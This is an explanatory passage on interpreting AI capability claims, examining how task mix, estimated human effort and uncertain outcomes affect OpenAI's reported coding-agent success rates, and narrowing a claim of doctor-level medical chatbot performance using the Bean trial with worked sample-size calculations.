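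These are real tasks that somebody needed done, an advantage over an artificial benchmark. Success rates vary widely by type of task, though. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A team that mostly writes serving code would expect far too much from the agents if it relied on the overall rate of 46%.

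The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, which could account for some of the rise. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from 20% to 50% of the work, overall success rises from 35.8% to 52%, although the agents haven't improved at either task. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents. OpenAI could separate these effects by standardising both months' results to the same task mix, or by giving the October agents a sample of the March tasks.

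A changing mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If 25% is the lowest success rate for any kind of task, and it applies to tasks of this length, then October's agents would have succeeded on at least 25% of March's tasks, whatever the mix. The actual rate in March was 23%, so the agents must have improved at some kinds of task, unless the tasks within each kind also became easier.

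The human comparator in OpenAI's figures is much weaker than "tasks that take people two to four hours" suggests, because the time bands are based on estimated human effort, according to EconoTimes. An error in the estimates could put a task in the wrong band. Someone who wrote the code might fix it in an hour, while a new colleague might need a day. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's original work on task length, had a firmer basis because Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

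Even a perfect estimate of the time would not give a human success rate, because some experiments turn out to be impossible and some bugs are never found. The agents' 46% would be about half the human rate if researchers completed 90% of these tasks within four hours, but close to the human rate if they completed 50%. To find out, the company could randomly assign some tasks to researchers and others to agents, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing who produced them.

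Success rates also depend on how uncertain outcomes are counted. The Rundown AI noted that the success charts in OpenAI's earlier report, from September, left them out. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks have an uncertain outcome and agents complete 46% of the other 800, which is 368 tasks. The success rate over all 1,000 could then be anywhere from 36.8% to 56.8%. Uncertain outcomes may well be most common under the degraded conditions studied here, where the request was vague or a tool failed.

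OpenAI's figures support the claim that agents can complete many real research tasks for skilled users, and that their success depends heavily on the kind of task. The people writing the requests are experts who use agents every day, so the figures don't show how agents would do for a less experienced user. The breakdown by kind of task also doesn't show how success changes with a vague request, an outdated document or a broken tool, or whether a person would cope better when a tool failed.

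### Rewriting a claim of human-level performance

People often cite high exam scores as evidence that language models answer medical questions as well as doctors. That claim does not specify who asks the question, which doctors, or what counts as an error. The trial by Bean and colleagues supports a narrower one:

In ten written scenarios, members of the public who consulted one of three chatbots from 2024 failed to name a relevant medical condition about two-thirds of the time. People who used their usual sources failed about 53% of the time.

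The operating condition is a lay user describing a problem in a chat, and the human baseline is similar people without a chatbot. An error is a failure to name any relevant condition. People with chatbots made this error more often than people without them, although the models alone did extremely well.

A claim about doctors would require a new trial in which members of the public described the same scenarios by text to either a chatbot or a doctor, without knowing which. If the error rates were 65% with a chatbot and 45% with a doctor, about 93 independent conversations on each side would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Conversations about the same scenario are not independent, so more would be needed. With ten conversations per scenario on each side and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the standard correction raises the number to about 260 per side, or roughly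 26 scenarios. Pairing the chatbot and doctor results by scenario could reduce that number.
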